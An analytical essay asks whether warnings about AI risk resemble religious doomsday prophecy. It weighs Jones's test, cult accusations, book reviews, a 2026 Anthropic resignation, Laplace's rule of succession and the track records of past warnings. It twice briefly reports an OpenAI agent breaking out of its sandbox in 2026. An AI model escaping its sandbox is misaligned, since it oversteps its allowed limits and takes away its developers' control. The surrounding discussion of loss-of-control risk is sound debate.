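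An optimist and a pessimist can agree on nearly everything except the outcome. Hughes's example is Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy, who expected the same technologies at about the same time, but Joy feared them and Kurzweil welcomed them. In 2005 they jointly condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they saw as a recipe for a weapon. A year later, a team at the US National Institutes of Health had used the genome to develop a vaccine. Secrecy would therefore have had a drawback, though the danger may still have been real.

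Hughes also cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly's observation that most people who predict a technological transcendence expect it within their own lifetimes. If wishful thinking explains this, it is a stronger reason to distrust near dates from people who hope to live for ever than from people who expect AI to kill them.

Hughes uses the four tendencies as prompts for self-examination, to make people ask whether they have overlooked an alternative. He does not claim that they can show who is right. He writes that great pessimism was entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that humanity would be helpless against a burst of gamma rays from colliding stars, so even a fatalist can be correct. He also thinks apocalyptic anxiety can be useful, and believes it helped to motivate the repair of old software before 2000.

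The symptom he stresses most is neglect of politics. He thinks all four tendencies lead people to underestimate what collective action could achieve. People who warn about AI do fairly well here, since most want governments or companies to reach agreements. The messianic tendency fits some AI companies better, because a company that considers the technology dangerous but builds it anyway has to believe that its involvement makes a special difference. That belief could be true, but people ought to ask what evidence the company has for it.

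Hughes also warns that impatience with politics can lead to violence. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept bombing data centres if necessary to stop superintelligence. They mean bombing by governments enforcing an international agreement, but a reader may still think the remedy far too dangerous, and can object to it on that ground without mentioning religion.

Warnings about AI best fit the category that the folklorist Daniel Wojcik calls *avertive apocalypticism* in a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Millennialism* (2011). This is the belief that a catastrophe is near but that people can prevent or postpone it. Many followers of modern visions of the Virgin Mary, for example, believe that prayer and repentance can hold back a divine punishment. Dorothy Martin's followers adopted a belief of this kind after the predicted flood failed to come, when she announced that their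 light had stopped it.

People who warn about AI recommend safety research, limits or a pause, and outsiders can investigate whether any of these would work. Anyone who predicts an epidemic unless people get vaccinated is also warning of a catastrophe that human action can avert. That description fits both warnings accurately, but it doesn't show whether either is true.

### Jones's test

Some scholars think such comparisons do more harm than good. Jones revisits two objections from the 1960s, when it was fashionable to describe communism as a disguised religion. The political theorist Judith Shklar complained in 1965 that the comparison blurred important distinctions. She considered the promise of eternal salvation essential to millennialism, and communists made no such promise. She also thought historians usually got closer to the truth by drawing distinctions than by finding continuities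 everywhere.

Blumenberg complained, as Jones does now, that the comparison is used as a weapon. Calling a modern idea a disguised religious one makes it look dishonest as well as irrational, because its supporters appear to be hiding where they got it.

Jones gives an example of how easily a determined reader can find allusions to scripture. When President George W. Bush announced air strikes on Afghanistan in October 2001, he said that the terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". Two scholars heard an allusion to the Book of Revelation, in which the powerful hide in caves from the wrath of God, but Jones prefers the literal reading.

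Jones proposes calling secular thought apocalyptic only when an author explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas and finds something appealing in them. Friedrich Engels meets this test because he praised Thomas Müntzer, an apocalyptic preacher of the Reformation, and read Müntzer's kingdom of God as a communist ideal. Jones accepts that the rule will miss writers who never acknowledge their religious influences. He says scholars can point out a resemblance in such cases but should admit that they don't know where it came from.

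Hughes's chapter describes several writers on AI to whom the test can be applied. John Smart, founder of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, clearly passes, because he often compares his vision of a global mind with the work of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who expected humanity to unite with God at an "Omega Point". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a weaker but still explicit link by using Teilhard's word "Omega" for the moment when machines surpass people.

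Kurzweil is a borderline case. His book *The Singularity Is Near* includes a picture of him holding a sign with the title on it, like a street prophet in a cartoon. The reference is a joke, so it is hardly evidence that prophecy inspired him.

Moravec, one of Geraci's main examples, is harder to classify. In a passage that Hughes quotes, Moravec writes that whatever fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this may happen to people who stay too long on Earth. Hughes reads this as tribulation and damnation for late adopters. But the passage names no religious source, and Moravec could just as well have got the idea from watching animals compete, so by Jones's standard we cannot tell whether it came from religion.

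So the clearest religious links in Hughes's chapter belong to people who looked forward to the change, not to people who warn about it.

Jones's test limits what critics can say about influence but leaves Hughes's claim about bias largely intact, because two people can make the same mistake independently. If AI researchers neglect alternative outcomes as some prophets did, the mistake matters whether or not Revelation influenced them. However, a critic who makes this argument needs examples of neglected alternatives, not just a list of similar images.

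### Does the comparison favour climate warnings?

The student essay *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that people should give climate change higher priority than AI because warnings about AI resemble religious prophecy and warnings about climate change do not. It mainly criticizes the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 0.1% from climate change.

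A discount for religious form would have to be enormous to reverse this ranking. Lowering AI's probability from 10% to climate change's 0.1% means moving from odds of 1:9 to odds of 1:999. For the form alone to justify that change, it would need a likelihood ratio of 9/999, or 1/111, which means that apocalyptic form would have to be 111 times as common among false warnings as among true ones. The student does not say how large the discount should be.

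The resemblance extends beyond AI. A reader who had worked on climate for almost ten years replied that environmentalism also has a strong apocalyptic streak, which researchers have compared with the beliefs of religious sects. The student answered that climate change is gradual, whereas the religious and AI apocalypses are both sudden. This difference is real, but it makes the comparison depend on one feature. Other features make environmentalism look more like apocalyptic religion, such as the slogan of "12 years" to avoid a climate catastrophe.

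Past predictions are a better basis for the ranking. Of the 17 older climate models that correctly projected warming, 10 also got the amount about right. The student contrasts them with AI research, where a 1973 British report described widespread disappointment and Japan's $850 million Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 "with a whimper". But these were failed promises about what AI would soon be able to do, so they are evidence about whether companies may succeed within years, not about whether people could control the result. They are also old, and most recent forecasts have underestimated progress. When a reader pointed out examples from the preceding years, the student accepted that they made the risk somewhat more credible.

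Readers raised another problem with comparing track records. The accurate climate predictions were about rising temperatures, and few climate scientists predict human extinction. Nobody has a record of successfully predicting human extinction from any cause. One reader also asked whether the first person to propose the greenhouse effect, in 1824, was closer to a prophet than a scientist, since temperatures had not yet started to rise. Someone can have good theoretical reasons for a prediction before any track record exists.

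The student weakens the essay's case in its last part by describing a gradual danger from AI, in which companies hand more and more decisions to systems that maximise profit. This account has no date and no sudden break, but people still lose control to machines with the wrong aims. If the student is right to take it seriously, much of the resemblance to religion comes from one way of describing the risk, and a listener who dislikes that version can examine the other.

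The 2022 essay's preference for work on climate change might still be justified, for instance because people know more about how to address it. The resemblance to religion would add little to that argument.

### The cult accusation

In his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski first answered the argument itself. He pointed out that a person is far more intelligent than a cat but may still fail to get one into a carrier, and that the Australian army largely failed when it used machine guns against emus. He also doubted that a mind could improve itself quickly without the long experience of the world that children need. These points address the premise that people might lose control, because they deny that greater intelligence brings power over everything less intelligent.

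The best reply is that humans collectively decide where cats live and how many are born, even if one person may lose to one cat. An AI that can run as thousands of cooperating copies would be more like a society than like one clever person. The cat example is therefore a poor guide to how such an AI would fare against humans, though this does not show that the AI would win.

Cegłowski then argued from what he called the outside view. If people in robes and beads invited you to their remote compound and presented an argument you could not refute, he said, you would be wise to stay away, because everything about them suggests a cult. He called belief in the singularity a "nerd apocalypse" and a religion for people who do not think they have one.

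Judging the warning about AI by who gives it is a form of the learned helplessness that Scott Alexander defended, and it has the same merits. It protects people who cannot judge the argument, though Cegłowski had just shown that he could. The result also depends on who is giving the warning. In 2016 a listener could associate it with a small and rather odd circle. By 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies had given versions of it, and so had Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. Anyone who judged the warning this way in 2016 should have changed their estimate somewhat since.

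In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that AI risk had developed into a millenarian apocalypse "cult", which had recruited some real experts and wealthy donors. He divided people who warn about AI risk into "Baptists", who sincerely believe their warnings, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from regulation. The names come from Prohibition, which preachers supported and smugglers profited from.

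Most of this is about people, but two of Andreessen's points concern the argument. He says that AI cannot want to kill anyone, because it is not alive and did not evolve to have desires. But the premises do not require life or malice. An AI agent that breaks out of its sandbox, as one of OpenAI's did in 2026, is out of its developers' control for a time, whether or not it wants anything. He makes a stronger point when he asks what would test the hypothesis, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. People who give warnings should answer him, at least for the premises they can test before a catastrophe.

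By Andreessen's own method, readers should also consider that he invests in AI companies. He can hardly object in principle to claims that everything is at stake, since his own essay takes an apocalyptic form by promising that AI will save the world. In a manifesto later that year, he called deaths that an unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

A more useful version of the cult accusation is that people who believe AI is dangerous did not reach that belief independently. Suppose, to invent a figure, that one expert's belief in the danger doubles the odds that it is real. If ten experts reached that belief independently, together they would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024. If nine of them had adopted it from the tenth, they would only double the odds. A close community with shared friends, employers and reading could therefore contain many sincere experts and still provide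 little more evidence than one of them.

Some members of the community worry about this. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and it supports much work on AI safety. A reader of the 2022 essay said that many people come to it from intense religious backgrounds, and suggested that stories of salvation or destruction offer them relief from uncertainty. The reader based this on impressions rather than a survey. The same question of whether people formed their views independently arises for sceptics who learned their scepticism from one another, and for investors who heard about the golden age in the same social circles.

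### Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The title of the Vox review says that "doomers" are not making an argument, but Samuel is more generous in the review itself. She found many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling", then read people who regard AI as normal technology and found them compelling too. She compares the experience to looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck, but never both at once. Samuel trained in philosophy and can usually tell which of two arguments is stronger, but she found it strangely difficult here.

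Samuel concludes that each side has a worldview, in which assumptions, evidence and values fit together so tightly that a faulty part is hard to see. She recommends examining each part separately. Her criticism concerns the argument, and she applies it to both sides. Since sceptics have a worldview too, calling a position a worldview is not an objection to it. Her account of her own experience is also a rare description of what losing the ability to tell strong arguments from weak ones might feel like. However, it comes from one reader, and the difficulty of the subject may have been the cause.

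She reports that Yudkowsky has put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5%, and Soares told her his estimate was above 95%. These claims are far stronger than the conclusion that loss of control is a real possibility. A critic who shows that nobody can be 99.5% sure has refuted the book's confidence, but not this weaker conclusion.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, attacks the way the book argues. Mechanize complains that nearly every chapter is a story or begins with a parable, and that one of the three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. It also complains that the book neither sets out its premises clearly nor offers a theory that data could refute. Detailed stories make events seem more likely than they are, so the complaint deserves attention despite Mechanize's commercial interest. But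 it applies to one presentation of the argument, and a sceptic can write out the premises without the parables and attack those.

In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot describes the predicted AI apocalypse as "no different than the ones of yesteryears", and infers from this resemblance alone that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. The inference fails, because an ancient anxiety can be about a real danger. People had imagined fire from heaven long before anyone built a nuclear missile, but governments in 1962 would have been foolish to dismiss the missiles for that reason.

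### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI for three years. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". A hundred million people saw the posts within about two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, reports that they had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as safety researcher Jan Leike's earlier resignation from OpenAI.

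The word "doomsayer" in The Information's headline *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* suggests a man with an end-of-the-world placard. Coxon's best-known lines, however, are about racing and gambling, not religion.

His posts combined different kinds of claim. When he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, he was reporting what his colleagues thought, and three years at the two companies made him a good witness to that. His colleagues could still be wrong, and his experience of pretraining gives him only some authority on whether AI could kill everyone.

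Outsiders could learn more from the reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. This admission bears directly on the premise that present methods do not reliably give AI the intended aims, and it carries some weight because it is unflattering to his employer.

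Hubinger also put the chance of extinction above 10%. In paddo's account the estimate is for "this decade", while Philip Ball, in his Prospect magazine article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says it is for the next decade. The first period would last only about four years and the second ten.

Ball, a science writer, finds it odd that a junior researcher drew so much attention by repeating a warning that others had given for years. He complains that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter answered only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball is right that this was a poor way to examine a probability. Someone could have asked how Hubinger arrived at it and what would lower it.

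Ball writes that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and not the numbers. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are too powerful for others to understand. If he is right, that is a good reason to distrust the industry's authority, and journalists should seek out experts who work outside it, but it is not a reason to think the risk is low. To reach that conclusion from the framing, Ball would need to show which premise the myth has led people to accept without evidence.

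Natasha Lennard wrote *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk joined the calls for a slowdown. She says Silicon Valley is again offering "millenarian narratives", and she sees "theological overtones" in the familiar story that AI is approaching a threshold that leads to destruction or salvation. She suggests that the warnings may be hype to attract investment. Whatever the executives believe, she writes, they benefit when people talk about extinction instead of data centres or AI in war.

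Lennard's account of the story's shape is accurate and treats hope and fear alike. Her suggestion about investment is less convincing, because she also notes that AI stocks had fallen during the alarm. It fits Coxon least, since he had given up his job. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction among readers, though Lennard may still be right about legislators with limited time.

The blogger paddo reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building AI. Paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the facts. They may have disagreed about some, such as how much good a careful company can do by continuing to compete, but their main dispute was evidently about the remedy. Calling Coxon a doomsayer does nothing to settle that dispute, because the description would fit Amodei, the chief executive he was leaving,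 almost as well.

### Why some people reject the extinction statement

These critics are journalists, investors and academics, and other people may have different reasons for doubt. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed American adults soon afterwards, most agreed with the statement and about a quarter disagreed.

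The researchers also sorted the reasons people gave in their own words. Among those who disagreed, the largest group, roughly a third, said other problems were more important. About a quarter rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Some of them may have dismissed the danger as science fiction, which is a response to genre, while others may have thought about it and found it implausible. The category does not separate these two reactions.

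Even if apocalyptic associations had put off that entire group, it would amount to a quarter of a quarter of the public, or about 6%. The more common objection, about priorities, matches the survey by Coleman and colleagues, in which Americans ranked extinction below healthcare and poverty. People who raise this objection may think other problems are more urgent without thinking that the warning sounds like a prophecy.

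The statement was also very undramatic for a sentence about extinction. It gave no date and did not mention a break with the past. More people might have objected to the genre if they had read Coxon's posts instead.

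## The track record of doomsday predictions

Prophets have been announcing the end of the world for some two thousand years, and it has not ended. If every prediction of this kind has failed, the next one will probably fail too. This is the strongest argument for discounting AI warnings that sound like prophecy, because it relies on a track record as well as a resemblance.

### Two hundred failures in a row

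A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case to, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases that turned out a given way. Forecasters take the *outside view* when they start from the base rate and ignore the details of the new case. This often works well. For example, a family can usually predict how long its new kitchen will take better from how long the neighbours' kitchens took than from the builder's schedule.

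In 2010 a blogger called taw applied the outside view to superhuman AI. Taw wrote that beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, formed a huge reference class with a 0% success rate, and that beliefs in almost omnipotent beings had done no better. Taw invited readers to name a convincing reference class in which superhuman AI was probable, and doubted that they could. The argument counts against predictions of a golden age as much as predictions of catastrophe.

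Briggs made a similar case in 2022. When readers asked which class Briggs meant, Briggs described claims that a godlike creature is coming, perhaps soon, and that people will enjoy heaven on earth if they prepare correctly and perish if they do not. Briggs thought this class was the natural starting point but accepted that some people have further evidence that moves them away from it.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end. All of them failed, but 200 failures cannot show that the chance of success is exactly zero, because a chance of one in a thousand would usually produce the same record. The *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, offers an estimate. If k out of n past cases succeeded, the probability that the next one will succeed is:

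(k + 1) / (n + 2)

If none of 200 doomsday predictions came true, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a probability of 1/202, or about 0.5%. The rule assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every success rate p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of 200 failures in a row is (1 − p)^200, so the record makes small values of p far more likely than large ones. The average of p, weighted by these updated probabilities, is 1/202.

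This figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1, halves it to about 0.25%. The rule also treats the predictions as independent, but some prophets set several dates and others borrowed their methods. If the list amounted to only 40 independent predictions, the rule would give 1/42, or 2.4%.

Even a 0.5% chance of everyone dying would mean an expected loss of about 40 million lives. So a sceptic who accepts the whole argument has a good reason to think an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but still needs another reason to ignore the risk.

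### Which past cases resemble AI?

The track record of doomsday predictions depends on which class of predictions is counted. The blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who pointed out in 1949 that one event belongs to many reference classes, which give it different probabilities.

One of Briggs's readers suggested three other comparisons. In 1942, a physicist says atomic weapons are coming. In January 2020, a doctor says a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province. In 1519, a scout tells the Aztecs that strangers have landed, and the ruler ignores the report because the priests' prophecies have always been wrong. The reader thought the European conquests were an especially good comparison because small groups with better technology overwhelmed much larger societies.

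The table applies Laplace's rule to three classes. The second row uses five famous warnings, which are listed in a later table. The figures in the third row are invented.

| Reference class | Came true | Cases | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end of the world | 0 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Technical warnings by specialists | 2 | 5 | 43% |
| Societies that met far stronger outsiders and lost their independence | 15 | 20 | 73% |

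The last two percentages are unsuitable as estimates for AI. Five famous warnings are a very poor sample, and real figures for conquest would depend on what counts as "far stronger". Averaging the three percentages does not solve the problem. The ordinary average is 39%, but a geometric average of the odds gives 18%, and adding a fourth class would change both.

Each comparison also leaves something out. AI companies can test their systems before releasing them, or decide not to build them, whereas the Aztecs had no say in whether the Spanish came. Some societies kept their independence, as Japan did after American warships arrived in 1853. Briggs's own class is also a poor fit because it includes a promise of heaven, which is not among the five premises of the AI risk argument.

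The reader who proposed the Aztec case also proposed a less dramatic one. Māori tribes that acquired European muskets fought as many as 3,000 battles and raids between 1807 and 1837. A tribe that armed itself first could gain territory, but the Māori as a whole lost heavily. This case is closer to the premise about competition than to any prophecy.

One reply to taw asked why the outside view works. Presumably it works because cases that look alike often have the same hidden causes. Kitchen renovations run late because parts go missing and builders take on too many jobs, and the next one will probably be delayed for the same reasons. Failed prophecies also have something in common, since nothing connected William Miller's arithmetic with the end of the world. A warning about AI belongs with them if nothing connects its premises with a loss of control. But the two sides disagree about whether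 anything does, so anyone who chooses the class has already judged the warning's content. *Multitudinous outside views* makes the same complaint, that if the choice is subjective, it starts to look like "inside-views all the way down".

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. There are no such statistics for machines that outperform people at most intellectual work, and more data about other things would not help much. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single prediction. An insurer with a million drivers can find out which groups it has misjudged and correct its prices, but humanity can permanently lose control of AI only once.

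The 0.5% figure is therefore a defensible starting point, but no more objective than the others. A sceptic who uses it should explain why how a warning sounds matters more for the comparison than the supposed cause of harm.

### Predictions that nobody could record as true

A list of doomsday predictions, such as Wikipedia's, cannot include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. This is true whether the success rate of such predictions is one in a million or one in three.

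The astronomer Milan Ćirković illustrates the effect with a toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In a version with invented figures, 500 of 1,000 inhabited planets suffer a disaster that only one civilisation in ten survives. Of the 550 civilisations left, 50 have a disaster in their past. A historian who surveyed them would put the chance of disaster at 9%, when it was 50%. Ćirković's "overconfidence parameter", the true probability divided by the apparent one, is 5.5 here and would be larger for a deadlier disaster.

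How much this matters depends on disputed assumptions. Suppose half of all possible worlds are safe, while in the other half humanity nearly always dies out. Someone who reasons as if they were picked at random from everyone alive in all those worlds should conclude that they are probably in a safe one, so survival is reassuring. But someone who reasons that they could only have found themselves in a surviving world, safe or not, learns nothing from being alive. *How to Select Observers* (2020) warns that changing the assumptions can completely change such effects, and asks anyone who invokes or denies them to state their assumptions carefully.

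The selection problem applies only to predictions of events that would leave no witnesses. Survivors would have noticed the flood that Dorothy Martin predicted for North America, or the return of Christ, so the failure of such predictions is evidence against the people who made them. The selection problem applies only partly to the AI risk argument, because people might lose control of AI and survive.

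Anyone who rejects the track record of doomsday predictions needs other evidence to estimate the probability, because an unusable record does not make a prediction any more likely. With no cases at all, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or 50%, which is absurdly high for a prediction that the world will end on a particular day.

### Near misses and smaller disasters

Near-disasters leave witnesses, so they can supply some of the missing evidence. Ćirković mentions a speculative hypothesis that the eruption of the Toba volcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, reduced humanity to around 1,000 people. Some nuclear near-misses are better documented. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

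Suppose there had been ten such crises, each with a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. So a world with a serious risk of nuclear war could easily have avoided one, as ours has. But nobody knows how close the real crises came to war. Optimists can cite Petrov's decision as evidence that the safeguards worked, though pessimists can reply that the safeguard in that case was one man's judgement.

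Predictions of mass death do sometimes come true. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. It is therefore a mistake to group a warning of millions of deaths with predictions that everyone will die, which have always failed.

*The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026) describes a false prophecy that accompanied a real disaster. In 1014 Wulfstan, the Archbishop of York, preached that the world was nearing its end. The world did not end, but a Viking army had already burned Oxford and King Æthelred had fled to Normandy. Robbins tells the story to mock grand visions of the apocalypse. A list of failed predictions would also include the sermon, although anyone in Oxford who heard it as a warning of serious trouble would have been right.

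For AI, the nearest equivalents are incidents such as the OpenAI agent that broke out of its sandbox. If companies reported every such incident, outsiders could count how often they happen and how often staff catch them early. But the counts would not show how a far more capable system would behave, just as small floods are a poor guide to a dam failure.

### Five warnings and what became of them

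Specialists have given many warnings of large new dangers, and the outcomes vary a good deal.

| Warning | What it predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Ehrlich, *The Population Bomb*, 1968 | Hundreds of millions of deaths from famine in the 1970s | Failed |
| Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, 1939 | A single uranium bomb might destroy a whole port | Came true |
| Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, 1974 | Gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone | Began to come true; action prevented most of the harm |
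| Computer specialists, 1990s | Software would mistake the year 2000 for 1900 and fail | Action prevented some of the harm; how much is disputed |
| World Health Organization, January 2020 | A new coronavirus threatened countries beyond China | Came true |

Ehrlich, a biologist, wrote that hundreds of millions would starve despite any emergency programmes. Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, far fewer than he had predicted. New varieties of wheat and rice were already raising harvests in Asia. Ehrlich cannot claim that his warning prevented the deaths, because he had said that no emergency programme could.

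In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that would make it possible. Szilard later drafted the letter that Einstein signed, and six years after that a single bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Szilard also feared that Germany would build the bomb first. That fear helped to create the weapon he was warning about, although Germany never came close to building one.

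During the same project, Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleagues calculated how fast the burning air would lose heat and concluded that the fire could not sustain itself. Their calculation was a much better reason to reject the warning than the failure rate of earlier doomsday predictions would have been.

Molina and Rowland used chemistry to predict ozone loss before anyone had observed it. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases responsible. The layer is now slowly recovering. This is probably the best example of a warning that worked, but someone who remembers only that the catastrophe never came could easily count it as another false alarm.

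The millennium bug is harder to classify. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though faulty software in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Sceptics of the spending point out that countries that prepared much less also had few problems. Those countries may have depended less on old computers, or benefited from repairs that others paid for, so the comparison does not show how much of the spending was necessary.

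When the World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, it knew of fewer than 8,000 cases of the new coronavirus. It later estimated that about 15 million more people than expected died in 2020 and 2021. Yet the headline of Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) treats Covid as an example of overreaction. Some of the measures against it were arguably excessive, but Covid is a poor example of a false alarm because it killed millions of people.

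Laplace's rule gives 43% if only the two plain successes are counted, as in the earlier table, and 57% if ozone is also counted as a success. A warning that prevents the harm it describes will look false to anyone who checks only whether the harm occurred. The person keeping score therefore has to decide how to treat such cases, and that decision can change the result as much as the evidence does.

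### An editorial's list of false prophets

Many critics offer a few examples instead of a base rate. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial from the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, opens with quotations from Coxon, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Ehrlich, and adds one from President Jimmy Carter. The editorial says its writers would be concerned about AI if they had not heard countless such predictions before.

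The Ehrlich quotation, that 100–200 million people a year would starve over the next ten years, closely matches a remark he made to the magazine *Mademoiselle* in 1970. The prediction was far too high; only about 50 million people a year were dying from all causes at the time.

The other three quotations have lost something important:

- *Coxon*: The editorial opens with "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." What Coxon wrote, as Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, reports, was that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could". The editorial gives his real words a few lines later.
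- *Thunberg*: The 2018 post attributed the warning to "a top climate scientist". The editorial presents it as her own. The five years in it were also a deadline for giving up fossil fuels, not a date for extinction.
- *Carter*: In 1977 Carter said the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s if consumption kept rising by 5% a year. The editorial leaves out the "if", and consumption rose much more slowly.

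Each cut made a speaker sound more certain than they had been. The list is more damning as a result, because it hides that the speakers were reporting a belief or stating a condition. Even with the missing words restored, some of these were still poor predictions. The warning that Thunberg passed on, for example, went far beyond what most climate scientists believed.

Accurate quotations would not have made the list much stronger. In 2024 Scott Alexander answered a similar argument, which he called the "coffeepocalypse": people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be harmless, so AI will be harmless too. He replied that people had also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. To use past panics as a reason for doubt, a critic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks hardly anyone has tried. (He adds that the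 fear of coffee may not have been so silly. Kings thought coffee houses would breed revolution, and some of them did.)

Alexander also argues that the value of an example depends on how it was found. A failed warning drawn at random from all past warnings would be slight evidence about the rest, but one that a critic found by looking for failures shows only that some warnings fail. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake when it repeats the story of Rutherford dismissing atomic power as "moonshine". Experts have also been right to call many things impossible, such as perpetual motion, so one famous error is almost no evidence that the doubters are wrong about AI.

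### Experts who always predict that nothing will happen

A person who rejects every alarming prediction will have an excellent record but may still be useless, as Alexander illustrates in a set of fables. In one, a security guard at a dull shop hears noises at night, and every time he checks, it is the wind. Eventually he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but he is no more useful than a rock with "there are no robbers" carved on it.

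In another fable, a volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally raise an alarm. Others secretly follow the rule that the volcano never erupts. The queen punishes the first group for false alarms and promotes the second, so after 500 years only rule-followers are left, and nobody warns her successor when the volcano erupts. The story is fairly plausible, because the chance of at least one eruption in 500 years is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

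Agreement among advisers who follow the rule is weak evidence, for the same reason as agreement among experts who adopted a belief from one another. If ten advisers follow the rule without ever looking at the lava, together they provide no more evidence than the rule itself.

The rule is still useful. A passer-by who knows nothing about volcanoes should bet against an eruption this year, and an adviser who panics at every odd smell is no more useful than one who always predicts no eruption. Alexander objects to people who claim to have examined a danger when they have only consulted its base rate. A critic who knows only that earlier doomsday predictions failed can fairly say that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, but should not present this as a conclusion drawn from studying AI.

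Alexander has a stake in the matter because he co-wrote *AI 2027*. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence against that estimate, favouring a sceptic who had said zero by a likelihood ratio of 1.25 to 1.5. Pinker also quotes the scenario's darker ending, in which AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, so it can't be counted as a failed prediction before then.

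### The record of forecasts about AI

The record of AI forecasts is more relevant than that of prophecies. Ball (2026) says in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes their predictions less reliable.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists failed predictions going back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work by 1985, and I. J. Good thought an "ultraintelligent" machine more likely than not by 2000. But the site sorts predictions only as false or still open, so it has no category for forecasts that came true.

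Over the past 18 months, forecasts have mostly erred the other way, by underestimating AI progress. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, though their predictions were fairly accurate if "six months" was taken to mean six to 18 months.

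The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those seven problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, a bolder forecast than most, but it had reached 94% by September.

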